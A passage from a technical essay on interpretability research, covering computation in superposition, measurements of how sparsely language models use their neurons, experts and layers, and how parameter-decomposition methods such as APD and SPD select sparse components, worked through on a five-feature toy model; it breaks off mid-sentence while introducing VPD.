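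*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) repaired the construction and showed what limits the number of circuits that can be active at once. An active circuit leaks a little of its signal into idle circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the idle circuits' weights still process this leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuits as noise. There are far more idle circuits than active ones, and from the second layer onward this returning noise is the largest source of error.

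The construction limits the noise by using the flat part of the ReLU. A neuron that serves only idle circuits has an input below zero, so a small disturbance leaves its output at zero. Noise gets through only at neurons that serve an active circuit, because their inputs must be above zero to pass the signal. Each additional active circuit needs more of these neurons, so more noise gets through.

Let $R$ be the number of circuits the network could hold if each had its own neurons, and let $z$ be the number active at once. The leak into idle circuits is about $\sqrt{z/R}$, as for stored features. The returning noise is about $\sqrt{zT}/R$ in the second layer and grows with the square root of the depth. For the worst inputs it is closer to $z\sqrt{T}/R$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Setting the noise equal to the signal gives a rough ceiling on the number of circuits, $T$. The table gives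 this ceiling for a network 4,096 neurons wide with circuits 4 neurons wide, so $R = 1{,}024$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Circuits active at once | Ceiling by typical error | Ceiling by worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210,000 | 42,000 |
| 32 | 33,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,500 | 100 |
| 300 | 3,500 | 12 |

Any entry below 1,024 means that sharing neurons is worse than not sharing them. If the output must be correct on every input, the benefit disappears at about 32 active circuits. If typical accuracy is enough, a few hundred can be active, though the network then has far fewer circuits in total and the active ones are a larger share of them. Real limits would be lower, because a computation with as much noise as signal is of little use. Keeping the noise to a tenth of the signal would divide every entry by 100, and sharing would then help only with about ten active circuits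 or fewer.

A network can use few mechanisms on an input even when many of its neurons fire. Linsefors and Bushnaq note that about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active, far more than in their construction, but they don't think this counts against the general idea. Two neurons can together compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is flat below 0 and above 1, so the pair blocks noise in both ranges, even though both neurons are firing above 1. They tentatively predict that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons, because any connection that lets in signal also lets in noise.

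*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits that apply to any construction. For a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m$ features in superposition takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. This agrees with Linsefors and Bushnaq's finding that the circuits together can't have more parameters than the network. But such bounds limit the total number of computations a network can hold, while the capacity argument is about how many can run at once.

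### Could a model use hundreds of components at once?

One objection in the forum debate is that we have no reason to think a model uses only a few components on each input; it might combine hundreds every time. An operating system may use thousands of its parts to complete a single task, yet people understand operating systems because the total number of parts is manageable and each part is well understood. On this view, choosing components so that few are active on each input gives short but possibly false explanations of single inputs, and it would be better to keep the total number of components small and accept that each input involves many of them.

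The capacity argument was the reply in that debate. The known ways for a layer to perform more computations than it has neurons work only if few of those computations receive a signal at once.

A thousand routines in an operating system can contribute to one task without corrupting each other's instructions, because each is stored at its own address. Circuits that share neurons have no such protection, so interference is a good reason to expect a network to use fewer mechanisms at once than an operating system does. But this argument works only if networks have too little room to keep all their mechanisms separate.

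A layer may well represent more features than it has neurons, at least where memorised facts are concerned, since a language model probably recognises more names than it has neurons in a layer. The usual evidence for this crowding is less conclusive than it looks, though. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons also appear when features have directions at right angles that don't line up with the neurons. Being able to read many combinations of features from a layer doesn't prove crowding either. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of features, although it hasn't been trained to use any of them. They suggest that this could explain why researchers can read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models, and they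 warn that a model may not use a readable concept in its computation.

Even if networks are crowded, the argument is strongest for mechanisms that almost everyone already expects to be idle most of the time. Facts about particular people, for example, are so numerous that they need to share space, and they can share it because each is rarely needed. Mechanisms for grammar or for tracking position in a sentence are probably far fewer, so a model could give them their own dimensions and run them on every input, as the example with 300 reserved dimensions showed. The reply therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of active components, but it makes it unlikely that a crowded network uses most of its components at once. This weaker conclusion is still enough for the strong form of the assumption if the network has many thousands of components.

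The reply also covers only constructions that people have found. Linsefors and Bushnaq think that avoiding their prediction that circuits use few neurons would take a completely different kind of noise reduction, and that this seems difficult with MLPs alone. They say layer normalisation and softmax, the function that attention uses to set its weights, might help, but they haven't investigated either. Ordinary language models use both.

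### Whether training produces such networks

All the constructions so far were designed by hand. The toy model of compressed computation, which Braun and colleagues introduced as a test for APD, seemed for some time to be a trained example. It has 50 ReLU neurons and has to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 separate inputs between −1 and 1, few of which are nonzero at a time. A residual connection carries $x_i$ past the neurons, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLUs.

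A network that doesn't share neurons between functions could compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored ReLU gives a mean squared error of $1/6$, so the average over all 100 is $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the functions alike. It looked as if the network had learned to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up. The model embeds its 100 inputs along random directions in a larger space and reads the outputs back along the same directions. As these directions are not exactly at right angles, the residual connection mixes a little of each input into the other outputs. The neurons then have to correct for this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues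 rewrote the task as learning

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the mixing. This allowed them to vary its strength or remove it.

Without $M$, the trained network no longer beat a loss of 0.083. With a weak random $M$, the loss fell almost in proportion to the strength of the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether the mixing merely helps training find a solution that works without it. They trained a network with mixing and then continued the training without it, and the loss immediately rose to 0.083 or above. They also found that the neurons mostly read and write along the 50 directions in which $M$ has positive eigenvalues, the directions it stretches without reversing.

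The title "Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition" includes "probably" because the paper does not fully explain how the network does its task. But the result of removing the mixing is hard to explain if the network was computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. The reply to the operating-system objection therefore lost what had looked like its only example from training.

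Part of the reason may be the squared error, under which ignoring half of the functions gives no higher loss than computing all of them somewhat badly. In a later experiment, researchers removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activated its own group of five to seven neurons, and every neuron belonged to several groups, much as in the random connections of Hänni and colleagues. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but this depends on details such as the loss.

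Other trained toy models match the theory only in part. *Computation in Superposition* compares a handcrafted network with a trained one at recognising valid pairs of first and last names. The trained network used the handcrafted mechanism for only part of the job. A toy model of the all-pairs AND task in *Compressed Computation* (2025) learned a dense circuit, in which reading off one AND requires combining very many neurons. The theory predicts that each circuit uses few neurons, but Linsefors and Bushnaq expect this prediction to fail in a network with a single computing layer, where leaked signals have no later layer through which to return. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that circuits in a one-layer toy model spread over many neurons, but became concentrated on a few when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network.

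In these toy models, the task itself keeps the number of active features low. In the experiment with the fourth-power loss, for instance, an average of two out of 100 inputs were nonzero. Such models can show that training exploits sparsity when the data are sparse, but not how sparse ordinary text is. Bushnaq and Mendel write that they don't know whether real-world data are sparse in the right way to favour circuits that are rarely active. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

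## Measurements of how much of a language model each input uses

Toy models are sparse partly because their designers feed them sparse inputs. To measure how much of a real language model is used on ordinary text, researchers have counted the neurons, attention heads or layers they can leave out without badly degrading the output. Most of these researchers wanted to make models run faster by skipping the parts an input doesn't need. None of these parts is a mechanism, so each count needs interpreting before it can serve as evidence about the sparse-mechanism assumption.

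### Neurons that output exactly zero

The output of a simple MLP is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where neuron $i$ reads the direction $k_i$ and writes the direction $v_i$. If $\sigma$ is the ReLU, many terms are exactly zero, and the outgoing weights $v_i$ of those neurons have no effect on that input.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how many neurons fire, meaning their output is nonzero, on each token in T5-Base. The model has twelve encoder layers, which process the input text, and twelve decoder layers, which generate the output. Each layer has 3,072 neurons. With random weights, about half of them fire on any token. After training, an average of 2.7% fired, or about 83 per layer, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12%. Each token passes through twelve layers, so roughly 1,000 neurons fire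 on it in total.

Different tokens use different neurons, as the sparse-mechanism assumption would lead us to expect. Li and colleagues showed this for the first layer by recording its neurons at 409,600 text positions. Every neuron fired at some point, a few fired about half the time, and 93.5% fired at less than a tenth of the positions. The low average in that layer is therefore not caused by the same few neurons firing every time while the others never fire.

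These figures are for single tokens, and a whole passage uses far more of the network. In the same layer, 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of positions. If a neuron fires on 1% of positions at random, it has a 99% chance of firing at least once in a 512-token passage. Real firing probably clusters by topic, which would lower that chance. Even so, a passage can use many neurons when each of its tokens uses only a few.

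The low firing rate may also have little to do with specialised parts. Li and colleagues trained image models with ReLU neurons on random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer fired. Activations also became sparse when they trained a model on an endless supply of random images with random labels. No pair came up twice, so there was nothing to memorise, and the sparsity could not have come from storing labels in many separate, rarely used lookups. A network can evidently have few firing neurons without having learned any meaningful mechanisms. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show for a simplified model that the first training steps push activations downwards.

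Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, looked more directly for specialised parts by testing whether neurons that fire together form functional groups. They fine-tuned T5 models on tasks such as judging sentiment and reading comprehension. In T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. The researchers then divided each MLP into groups of 32 neurons that often fire together, and trained a small network to predict which groups an input would need. The models kept over 95% of their original performance when they ran only the predicted groups, which used 10% to 30% of their MLP parameters.

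One of their controls suggests that the groups matter less than this result implies. The researchers divided T5-Large's neurons into random groups and kept the 20% of groups with the largest total output on each input. Accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 81.3% to 80.0% with random groups, and to 80.8% with groups of neurons that fire together. Random groups are not functional units, so most of the reduction in computation must come from a few neurons producing most of the output. Grouping neurons that fire together helped more when the small network had to predict which groups to run (79.0% accuracy, against 75.0% for random groups), presumably because related neurons are easier to predict.

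Zhang and colleagues also found that in T5-Small, with a fifth of the groups running at a time, some groups ran on more than 80% of the inputs and others on fewer than 10%. All of these inputs came from one sentiment task, so some groups may run even less often on varied text. The result still fits the reading of the assumption on which most mechanisms are unused on most inputs, but some are nearly always on.

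In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the test to attention heads and to much larger models, the OPT family with up to 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice. In the first run they noted which heads and neurons produced large outputs, and in the second they used only those. The model's predictions and task performance stayed about the same when they dropped up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons, which they estimated to be about 85% of the parameters. The heads they could drop tended to spread their attention evenly over the text, and different inputs needed different heads.

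This is a joint removal test, so it could miss pairs of heads that cancel each other.

### Models whose neurons are never quite off

Most current language models have replaced the ReLU with gated neurons, whose output is a product of two readings of the input:

$$s_i = (u_i \cdot x)\;\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The SiLU is close to zero for very negative $z$ but exactly zero only at $z = 0$, so practically every neuron adds something to every output. The number of neurons counted as in use therefore depends on how much error one accepts.

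In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept just enough of the largest neuron outputs, for each token and layer, to make up a chosen share of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. They lowered that share until the model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and language tasks fell below 99% of the original, the lowest level they accepted. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest base model in each of three families. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

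| Model | Neurons per layer | Share they could drop | Neurons kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44% | 4,600 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66% | 9,500 |

Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are sparser, which is generally true of the percentage of neurons needed for each token, but the number needed rises with model size in every family. Li and colleagues found the same when they made T5 wider. If sparsity is meant to keep the explanation of a single output short, the number matters more than the percentage, and thousands of neurons per layer are too many for a short explanation.

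The figures also depend on the task and the training. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-27B could do without 84% of its neurons, ten percentage points more than the base model. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, could do without 83% on questions about everyday physics but only 51% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their results as lower bounds, since a rule fitted to each layer might drop more. On the other hand, accuracy is a looser standard than parameter decomposition's aim of preserving the model's probabilities, because a model can keep choosing the right answer from a list while its probabilities shift considerably.

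However, a measure based on probabilities gives similar results. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only the neurons with the largest outputs in several recent models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Dropping 70% of the neurons in each MLP raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models.

That experiment used the exact neuron outputs to choose what to drop, which saves no computation because every neuron has to be computed first. Practical methods have to predict which neurons matter, and they lose more performance. When *Prox* used a low-compute estimate to cut MLP computation by 70%, the average task score fell from 76.1 to 68.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.1 to 58.7 for Qwen3-4B. Some of this loss comes from dropping more neurons, about 77% by the paper's formula, to offset the computation used by the estimate.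 The lower scores mostly reflect how hard it is to predict which neurons matter, so the test with exact outputs is the better guide to how many do.

Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports on two models that use a squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, an average of 92.7% of neuron outputs were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share of zeros rose from about half to 82% early in training.

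Nemotron-H-8B and Llama3.1-8B are about the same size, but the first can run on about 7% of its neurons, while the second needs nearly half. These figures come from different tests, and the models differ in other ways too. Still, it would be surprising if one model used seven times as many facts and rules as the other to continue the same sentence. The choice of activation function seems to affect how many neurons a model uses, without necessarily affecting how many mechanisms it needs.

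### What neuron counts can establish about mechanisms

A neuron's outgoing weights form a rank-one piece of the MLP's output matrix, which maps that neuron's activation to one direction. Removing neurons therefore tests one way to split the matrix into rank-one pieces, the split by columns. On a typical token, the gated models above need between a quarter and slightly more than half of these pieces, and ReLU models need far fewer. The sparsest split into rank-one pieces can't need more than the split by columns does, at least under the same joint removal test and tolerance. These results support the idea that networks don't use all their parameters on every input. They also give parameter decomposition a benchmark, because a method that looks for sparse splits should do at least as well as the neurons.

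Converting the number of active neurons into a number of active mechanisms is much harder, because the same number of neurons is compatible with very different numbers of mechanisms. Suppose that six neurons fire. If each mechanism uses two neurons and no two mechanisms share a neuron, three mechanisms are active. If each mechanism uses two neurons but any pair can serve a mechanism, as many as fifteen could be active, although interference would probably stop a network from running them all at once. If one mechanism uses all six neurons, only one is active.

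A silent neuron is also ambiguous, because an active mechanism may be keeping its pre-activation below zero. In that case, the mechanism needs some of the neuron's incoming weights, but a count of firing neurons leaves them out.

### Experts

Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their parameters by design. In the standard version, which *cMoLLM at Scale* (2026) sets out, each MLP gives way to $N$ experts, and the layer computes

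$$\text{MoE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k(x)\,E_k(x),$$

where the gate sets all but the $K$ largest weights $g_k(x)$ to zero. The skipped experts contribute exactly nothing. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer for each token, and about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. The share of parameters is larger than the share of experts because other parts, such as the attention layers, run on every token. OLMoE-7B-A1B, a smaller model that Szatkowski and colleagues tested along with it, uses 8 of 64 experts and about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters.

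These models show that good predictions don't require most of a network's parameters at once. They satisfy the strong form of the assumption for mechanisms that lie inside a single expert, because those mechanisms are idle whenever the expert is. But this sparsity is built in, and it may be overstated even for mixture-of-experts models. If several experts each learn their own copy of a common grammar rule, most of the copies are idle on any token even though the rule is in constant use.

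An expert is also much too large to be a mechanism. Each one is a complete MLP with its own neurons, and the designers decide how many experts there are and how many run. The gate selects eight experts whether the token is a comma or part of a difficult step in a proof, though the number of mechanisms needed presumably differs. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied their neuron test inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that each expert could drop at least as large a share of its neurons as ordinary models can. The average share hardly changed from task to task, but some experts in a layer could drop far more than others. So most of an active expert may be irrelevant to the current token, and someone trying to explain the expert's output would still have to find the relevant part.

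### Layers

Deleting almost any single block from a residual image network does little harm, which Veit and colleagues explained by comparing the network to an ensemble of shallow ones. A measurement in *Deja Vu* suggests another reason. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total. Liu and colleagues compared this total before and after each layer of OPT-175B and found that, from the second layer on, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees. Removing one such layer therefore barely changes the input to later layers. But these changes can add up, and twelve such turns in the same direction would rotate the vector by more than a right angle. A part of a network can be easy to remove because its contribution is small compared with the total, even if it contributes on every input.

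Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that a residual network behaves like an ensemble that changes during training. At first the ensemble consists mostly of paths shorter than half the network's depth, but the paths that matter become longer as training continues. Longer paths run through more blocks, so a fully trained network presumably relies on more of its blocks together than the comparison with an ensemble of shallow networks suggests.

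### Features that are active on much of the text

The measurements so far show that many parts of a language model are unused or nearly unused on a given token. Evidence against the strong form of the assumption would have to show that many things are in use nearly all the time. Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence of this. They are trained to use few of their dictionary directions, called latents, at a time, but they usually end up with some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on half.

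*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dense latents are a flaw of the training method, as researchers had suspected. The team removed the directions of all the dense latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. Training for longer didn't eliminate them either. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations, though this experiment alone doesn't show that the model uses those directions.

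Sun and colleagues found plausible uses for some dense latents. In the early layers, many track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction, such as whether a full stop is due. In the last layer, some dense latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter.

The best causal evidence concerns a group of latents that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these latents changed how spread out the predicted probabilities were. Holding the scaling factor in the layer's normalisation step fixed made this effect much smaller. The latent apparently adjusts the model's confidence by changing the size of the activations, which changes how much the normalisation shrinks everything else. Such a mechanism could well be active on nearly every token.

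Dense latents are nevertheless a small part of the dictionary. In the last layer's dictionary, 0.4% of the latents had little direct effect on predictions. Three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of all the dense latents, so about 0.75% of the dictionary was dense. That is about 120 latents if the dictionary had 16,384 entries. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line, so there are fewer separate dense directions than dense latents.

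Latents that fire on many tokens make up a larger share of the latents active on a given token than of the whole dictionary. If each of 120 latents fires on at least a tenth of the tokens, an average token has at least twelve of them active. So more than 99% of the dictionary can be sparse, as the strong form of the assumption holds, while an explanation of an average token still has to include a dozen or more latents that have little to do with that token in particular.

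A dense feature also need not belong to a dense mechanism. Sun and colleagues describe pairs of latents in the middle layers that seem to mark which of a text's topics is current. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent in a pair, the continuation often moved towards the topic it had marked in that document. The effect was usually unclear when judged against examples from other documents. If the model does store the current topic in these directions, they are nearly always in use, but the mechanisms that write a particular topic to them, such as healthcare, may run only rarely. Counting dense latents could then overstate the number of dense mechanisms.

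A sparse autoencoder could also understate how much of the model each input uses, because its training pushes it towards sparse descriptions. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. They suggest that methods such as APD might find features that are not sparse, since these methods look for sparse use of parameters.

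### Small contributions that add up

The strong form would also be hard to defend if models commonly produced answers by adding many small contributions. When a model recalls which sport a player is known for, the first name might add a little support for "basketball", the surname some more, and the question might raise all sports. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one mechanism might favour numbers in the nineties and another numbers that end in 5, and only 95 would get support from both. A single answer could depend on hundreds of such mechanisms, none of which looks important by itself.

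Sparsity tests that keep only the largest outputs are badly suited to finding this. Liu, Chen and colleagues observe in *Prox* that the neuron outputs in a gated MLP roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Suppose one drops a share $p$ of the outputs, starting with the smallest, and let $a = -\ln(1-p)$. The rest then contain

$$\frac{1-p}{2}\,(a^2 + 2a + 2)$$

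of the sum of squares, which is 88% when 70% of the neurons go. By this measure, the dropped neurons look negligible.

For the same distribution, the neurons that remain contain only $(1-p)(1+a)$ of the sum of absolute values, or 66%, so the dropped ones make up about a third. The sum of squares is the right guide if the neurons write in unrelated directions, because the small contributions then mostly cancel. If the neurons all push towards the same answer, the small contributions add up, and dropping them could remove about a third of the support for that answer.

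Dropping neurons raises the average loss only slightly, which suggests that the small contributions mostly cancel on ordinary text, but the loss could still rise sharply on a few tokens. A 3% rise in perplexity means an average extra loss of about 0.03 per token. The loss could have risen by 0.03 on every token, or by 3 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the others, which would make the correct answer about twenty times less likely on the affected tokens. Names, dates and the results of sums make up a small part of most text, so a model could lose much of its ability to recall facts or do arithmetic with hardly any change in its average perplexity.

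## How the assumption selects components that can be removed on most inputs

Parameter decomposition does not try to infer the number of active mechanisms from counts of neurons, heads or experts. It assumes that the number is small and uses this to choose among the possible splits of the weights. The reasoning has five steps:

1. The network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms.
2. Only a few mechanisms are active on any one input.
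3. We can remove the mechanisms that are inactive on an input, in any combination, without changing the output.
4. So if we split the weights into the true mechanisms, most of the parts are removable on most inputs.
5. So we should search for the split whose parts are removable most often, and take those parts to be the mechanisms.

Braun and colleagues regard the first step as an empirical question for any real network, and the third is little more than the definition of "inactive". The fourth follows from the first three. The fifth does not follow, because it concludes that a split is correct from the fact that it has the most of a property the correct split should have, and an incorrect split could have more of that property than the correct one.

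The fifth step works only if the parts of a wrong split are never removable more often than the true mechanisms. The data must also include inputs that use one mechanism without another, or the rule cannot separate the two. The step also requires a practical way to find the best split, since nobody can try them all.

Braun and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they think it reasonable to define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour on each input. This makes the fifth step true by definition, but it is no longer obvious that a "mechanism" in this sense does one job. Bushnaq and colleagues more carefully call components with the desired properties strong candidates for the true mechanisms. That seems better, and it makes toy models useful, because we already know their mechanisms and can compare the candidates with them.

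### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition, in which five features share a two-dimensional layer, is small enough to check by hand. It computes

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $x$ holds the strengths of the five features, $W$ compresses them into two numbers, and $W^\top$ expands these back into five. The network's task is to reproduce its input. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature, and the five columns form a pentagon:

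$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.20 & 0.37 & -0.97 & -0.97 & 0.37 \\ 0 & 1.14 & 0.71 & -0.71 & -1.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank two, so we can build it from two rank-one pieces. The obvious choice is one piece for each row. When only the first feature is present, the second row contributes nothing and we can remove it, but each of the other four features needs both rows. Choosing a different pair helps only a little. One piece is enough for a feature only if the feature's direction lies along the direction that piece writes, and no two corners of a pentagon lie on the same line through the centre. At least three of the five features therefore need both pieces.

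The alternative is to split $W$ by columns into five pieces, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. If a feature is absent, its piece multiplies zero and we can remove it. The number of active pieces then equals the number of features present. In the experiments of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each feature was present with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, which gives these shares:

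| Features present | Share of inputs | Active pieces, split by columns | Active pieces, split by rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4% | 1 | usually 2 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 3 to 5 | 2 |

The split by columns has fewer active pieces than the split by rows when one feature is present, but more when at least three are. Averaged over all inputs, it has 0.25 active pieces, compared with about 0.4 for the split by rows, so the rule selects it. This choice depends on the data as well as the weights. If each feature were present more than about a third of the time, the rule would select the split by rows for the same matrix.

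The dependence does no harm in this model, because training produces the pentagon only when the data are sparse enough. The same sparsity that makes the network store five features in two dimensions also makes the rule yield five pieces. But running the method on unusually dense data could give a different result for the same network.

### Why the output matrix also splits into five

The second matrix, $W^\top$, is harder to split because its inputs overlap. It also has five natural pieces, where piece $j$ reads the direction of feature $j$ in the hidden layer and writes to output $j$. But the pentagon's directions are not at right angles, so all five pieces respond when one feature is present, and removing a piece whose feature is absent changes what the ReLU receives.

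Suppose that each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and that every output has a bias of −0.447. With these values, the network reproduces a single feature of strength 1 exactly. Let $m$ be the share of a piece that remains after ablation. The five outputs are then as follows:

| Output | Response of its piece | Input to the ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature present | 1.447 | $1.447m - 0.447$ | 1 if $m = 1$, less otherwise |
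| Its two neighbours | 0.447 | $0.447m - 0.447$ | 0 for every $m$ from 0 to 1 |
| The two far corners | −1.171 | $-1.171m - 0.447$ | 0 for every $m$ from 0 to 1 |

We have to keep all of the first piece. We can remove any amount of the other four, and the amounts can differ because each piece writes only to its own output. The five-piece split therefore passes the any-combination test with one active piece.

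This result depends on the ReLU and the bias. Without them, removing a neighbour's piece would change that neighbour's output from 0.447 to 0, and removing a far corner's piece would change that corner's output from −1.171 to 0. All five pieces would be active on every input that contains a feature, and the rule would select a split into two pieces.

The network can make mistakes when an input contains several features. Suppose two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1. The response for each is $1.447 - 1.171 = 0.276$, which is too weak to overcome the bias, so the network outputs zero for both. The feature between them is absent, but its response is $0.447 + 0.447 = 0.894$, which leaves 0.447 after the bias. In the second matrix, the only active piece is the one for this absent feature. This is correct, because the decomposition has to explain what the network does,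 including its mistakes.

Standard matrix methods could not find this solution. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to each other, returns at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two here. Their method, APD, found five components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of $W$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. APD was hard to train on this model and worked better on one with 40 features in ten dimensions. SPD matched the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within 1%.

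### Three ways to train the components

APD, SPD and VPD all search for a good split by gradient descent, starting from random components and adjusting them to lower a loss. In APD and SPD, one term of the loss makes the components add up to the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} \propto \Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2.$$

The remaining terms express the demand for few active components, and this is where the methods differ most.

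APD begins by estimating how much each component matters on an input. It uses the gradient of each output with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the weights change. For a network with $d$ outputs $f_o$, the attribution of component $c$ is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \big( \nabla_\theta f_o(x\,|\,\theta^*) \cdot P_c \big)^2 }.$$

This is roughly how far the outputs would move if we removed the component and the network were linear. APD then keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, runs the network on their sum alone, and compares the result with the original output. Writing $K(x)$ for the components it keeps, the full loss is

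$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta\, D\Big( f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\; f\big(x\,\big|\textstyle\sum_{c \in K(x)} P_c\big) \Big) + \alpha \sum_{c \in K(x)} \sum_l \lVert P_{c,l} \rVert_p^p.$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The last term adds up the singular values of each component's matrix in layer $l$, each raised to a power $p$ below 1, which pushes the matrices towards low rank. Without this kind of term, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution.

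APD implements the sparse-mechanism assumption by activating an average of $k$ components per input, and the researcher has to guess a suitable $k$ in advance. The limit applies to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active components than others. Braun and colleagues found that too large a $k$ spreads one function over several components, because APD still activates the set number of components when the input contains too few features. For a language model, a good value of $k$ is part of what researchers hope to discover.

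The attributions are also unreliable where a network is far from linear. In the suppression example from earlier, removing component B would switch a ReLU neuron on. But the gradient of a ReLU below zero is zero, so B's attribution is zero and APD would treat B as irrelevant. Braun and colleagues mention a similar failure in attention heads when the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position, so small changes have hardly any effect.

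SPD replaces both the attributions and the fixed number. A small network predicts the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each subcomponent, and SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask between $g_c(x)$ and 1. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[ D\big( f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\, f(x\,|\textstyle\sum_c m_c P_c) \big) \Big] + \beta_2\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c(x)^p,$$

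where $\mathbb{E}_m$ is the average over random masks, which SPD estimates from a single sample at each training step. The layerwise term repeats the comparison with masks in only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.

The last two kinds of term pull in opposite directions. Lower importances reduce the penalty, but they allow more severe ablations, which change the output more. A simplified case shows where the balance lies. Suppose that removing a subcomponent changes the output by $e$, in proportion to the amount removed, and that $D$ is the squared error. Averaged over the random masks, the error is $(1-g)^2 e^2/3$. If we add a penalty of $\beta g$ and minimise the sum, we get

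$$g = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2e^2}\Big).$$

The penalty strength $\beta$ sets the smallest effect that counts as activity. With $\beta = 0.003$, an effect of 1 gives an importance above 0.99, an effect of 0.1 gives 0.55, and an effect of 0.05 gives zero.

The loss that scores a split also changes it during training. In the pentagon example, both row pieces have high importance on most inputs that contain a feature, so the penalty is high. Lowering the importances alone would damage the output, so the penalty can fall without that damage only if training changes the pieces until each matters on fewer inputs. Cutting an active piece into two identical halves would not help, because both halves would be necessary and the penalty would double.

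The random masks also let training correct any damage done by a subcomponent with an importance of zero, because that subcomponent still takes part at a random strength. In APD, comparing outputs corrects only the $k$ selected components. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, this is one reason SPD is easier to train. Another is that SPD penalises importances rather than the size of the weights, so its pieces do not shrink as APD's did.

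SPD also needs far less memory than APD. Each APD component is as large as the whole network, while an SPD subcomponent consists of two vectors. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, an SPD subcomponent has 3,840 numbers and an APD component has about 2.4 million.

VPD keeps this set-up but adds masks designed to do as much damage as possible:

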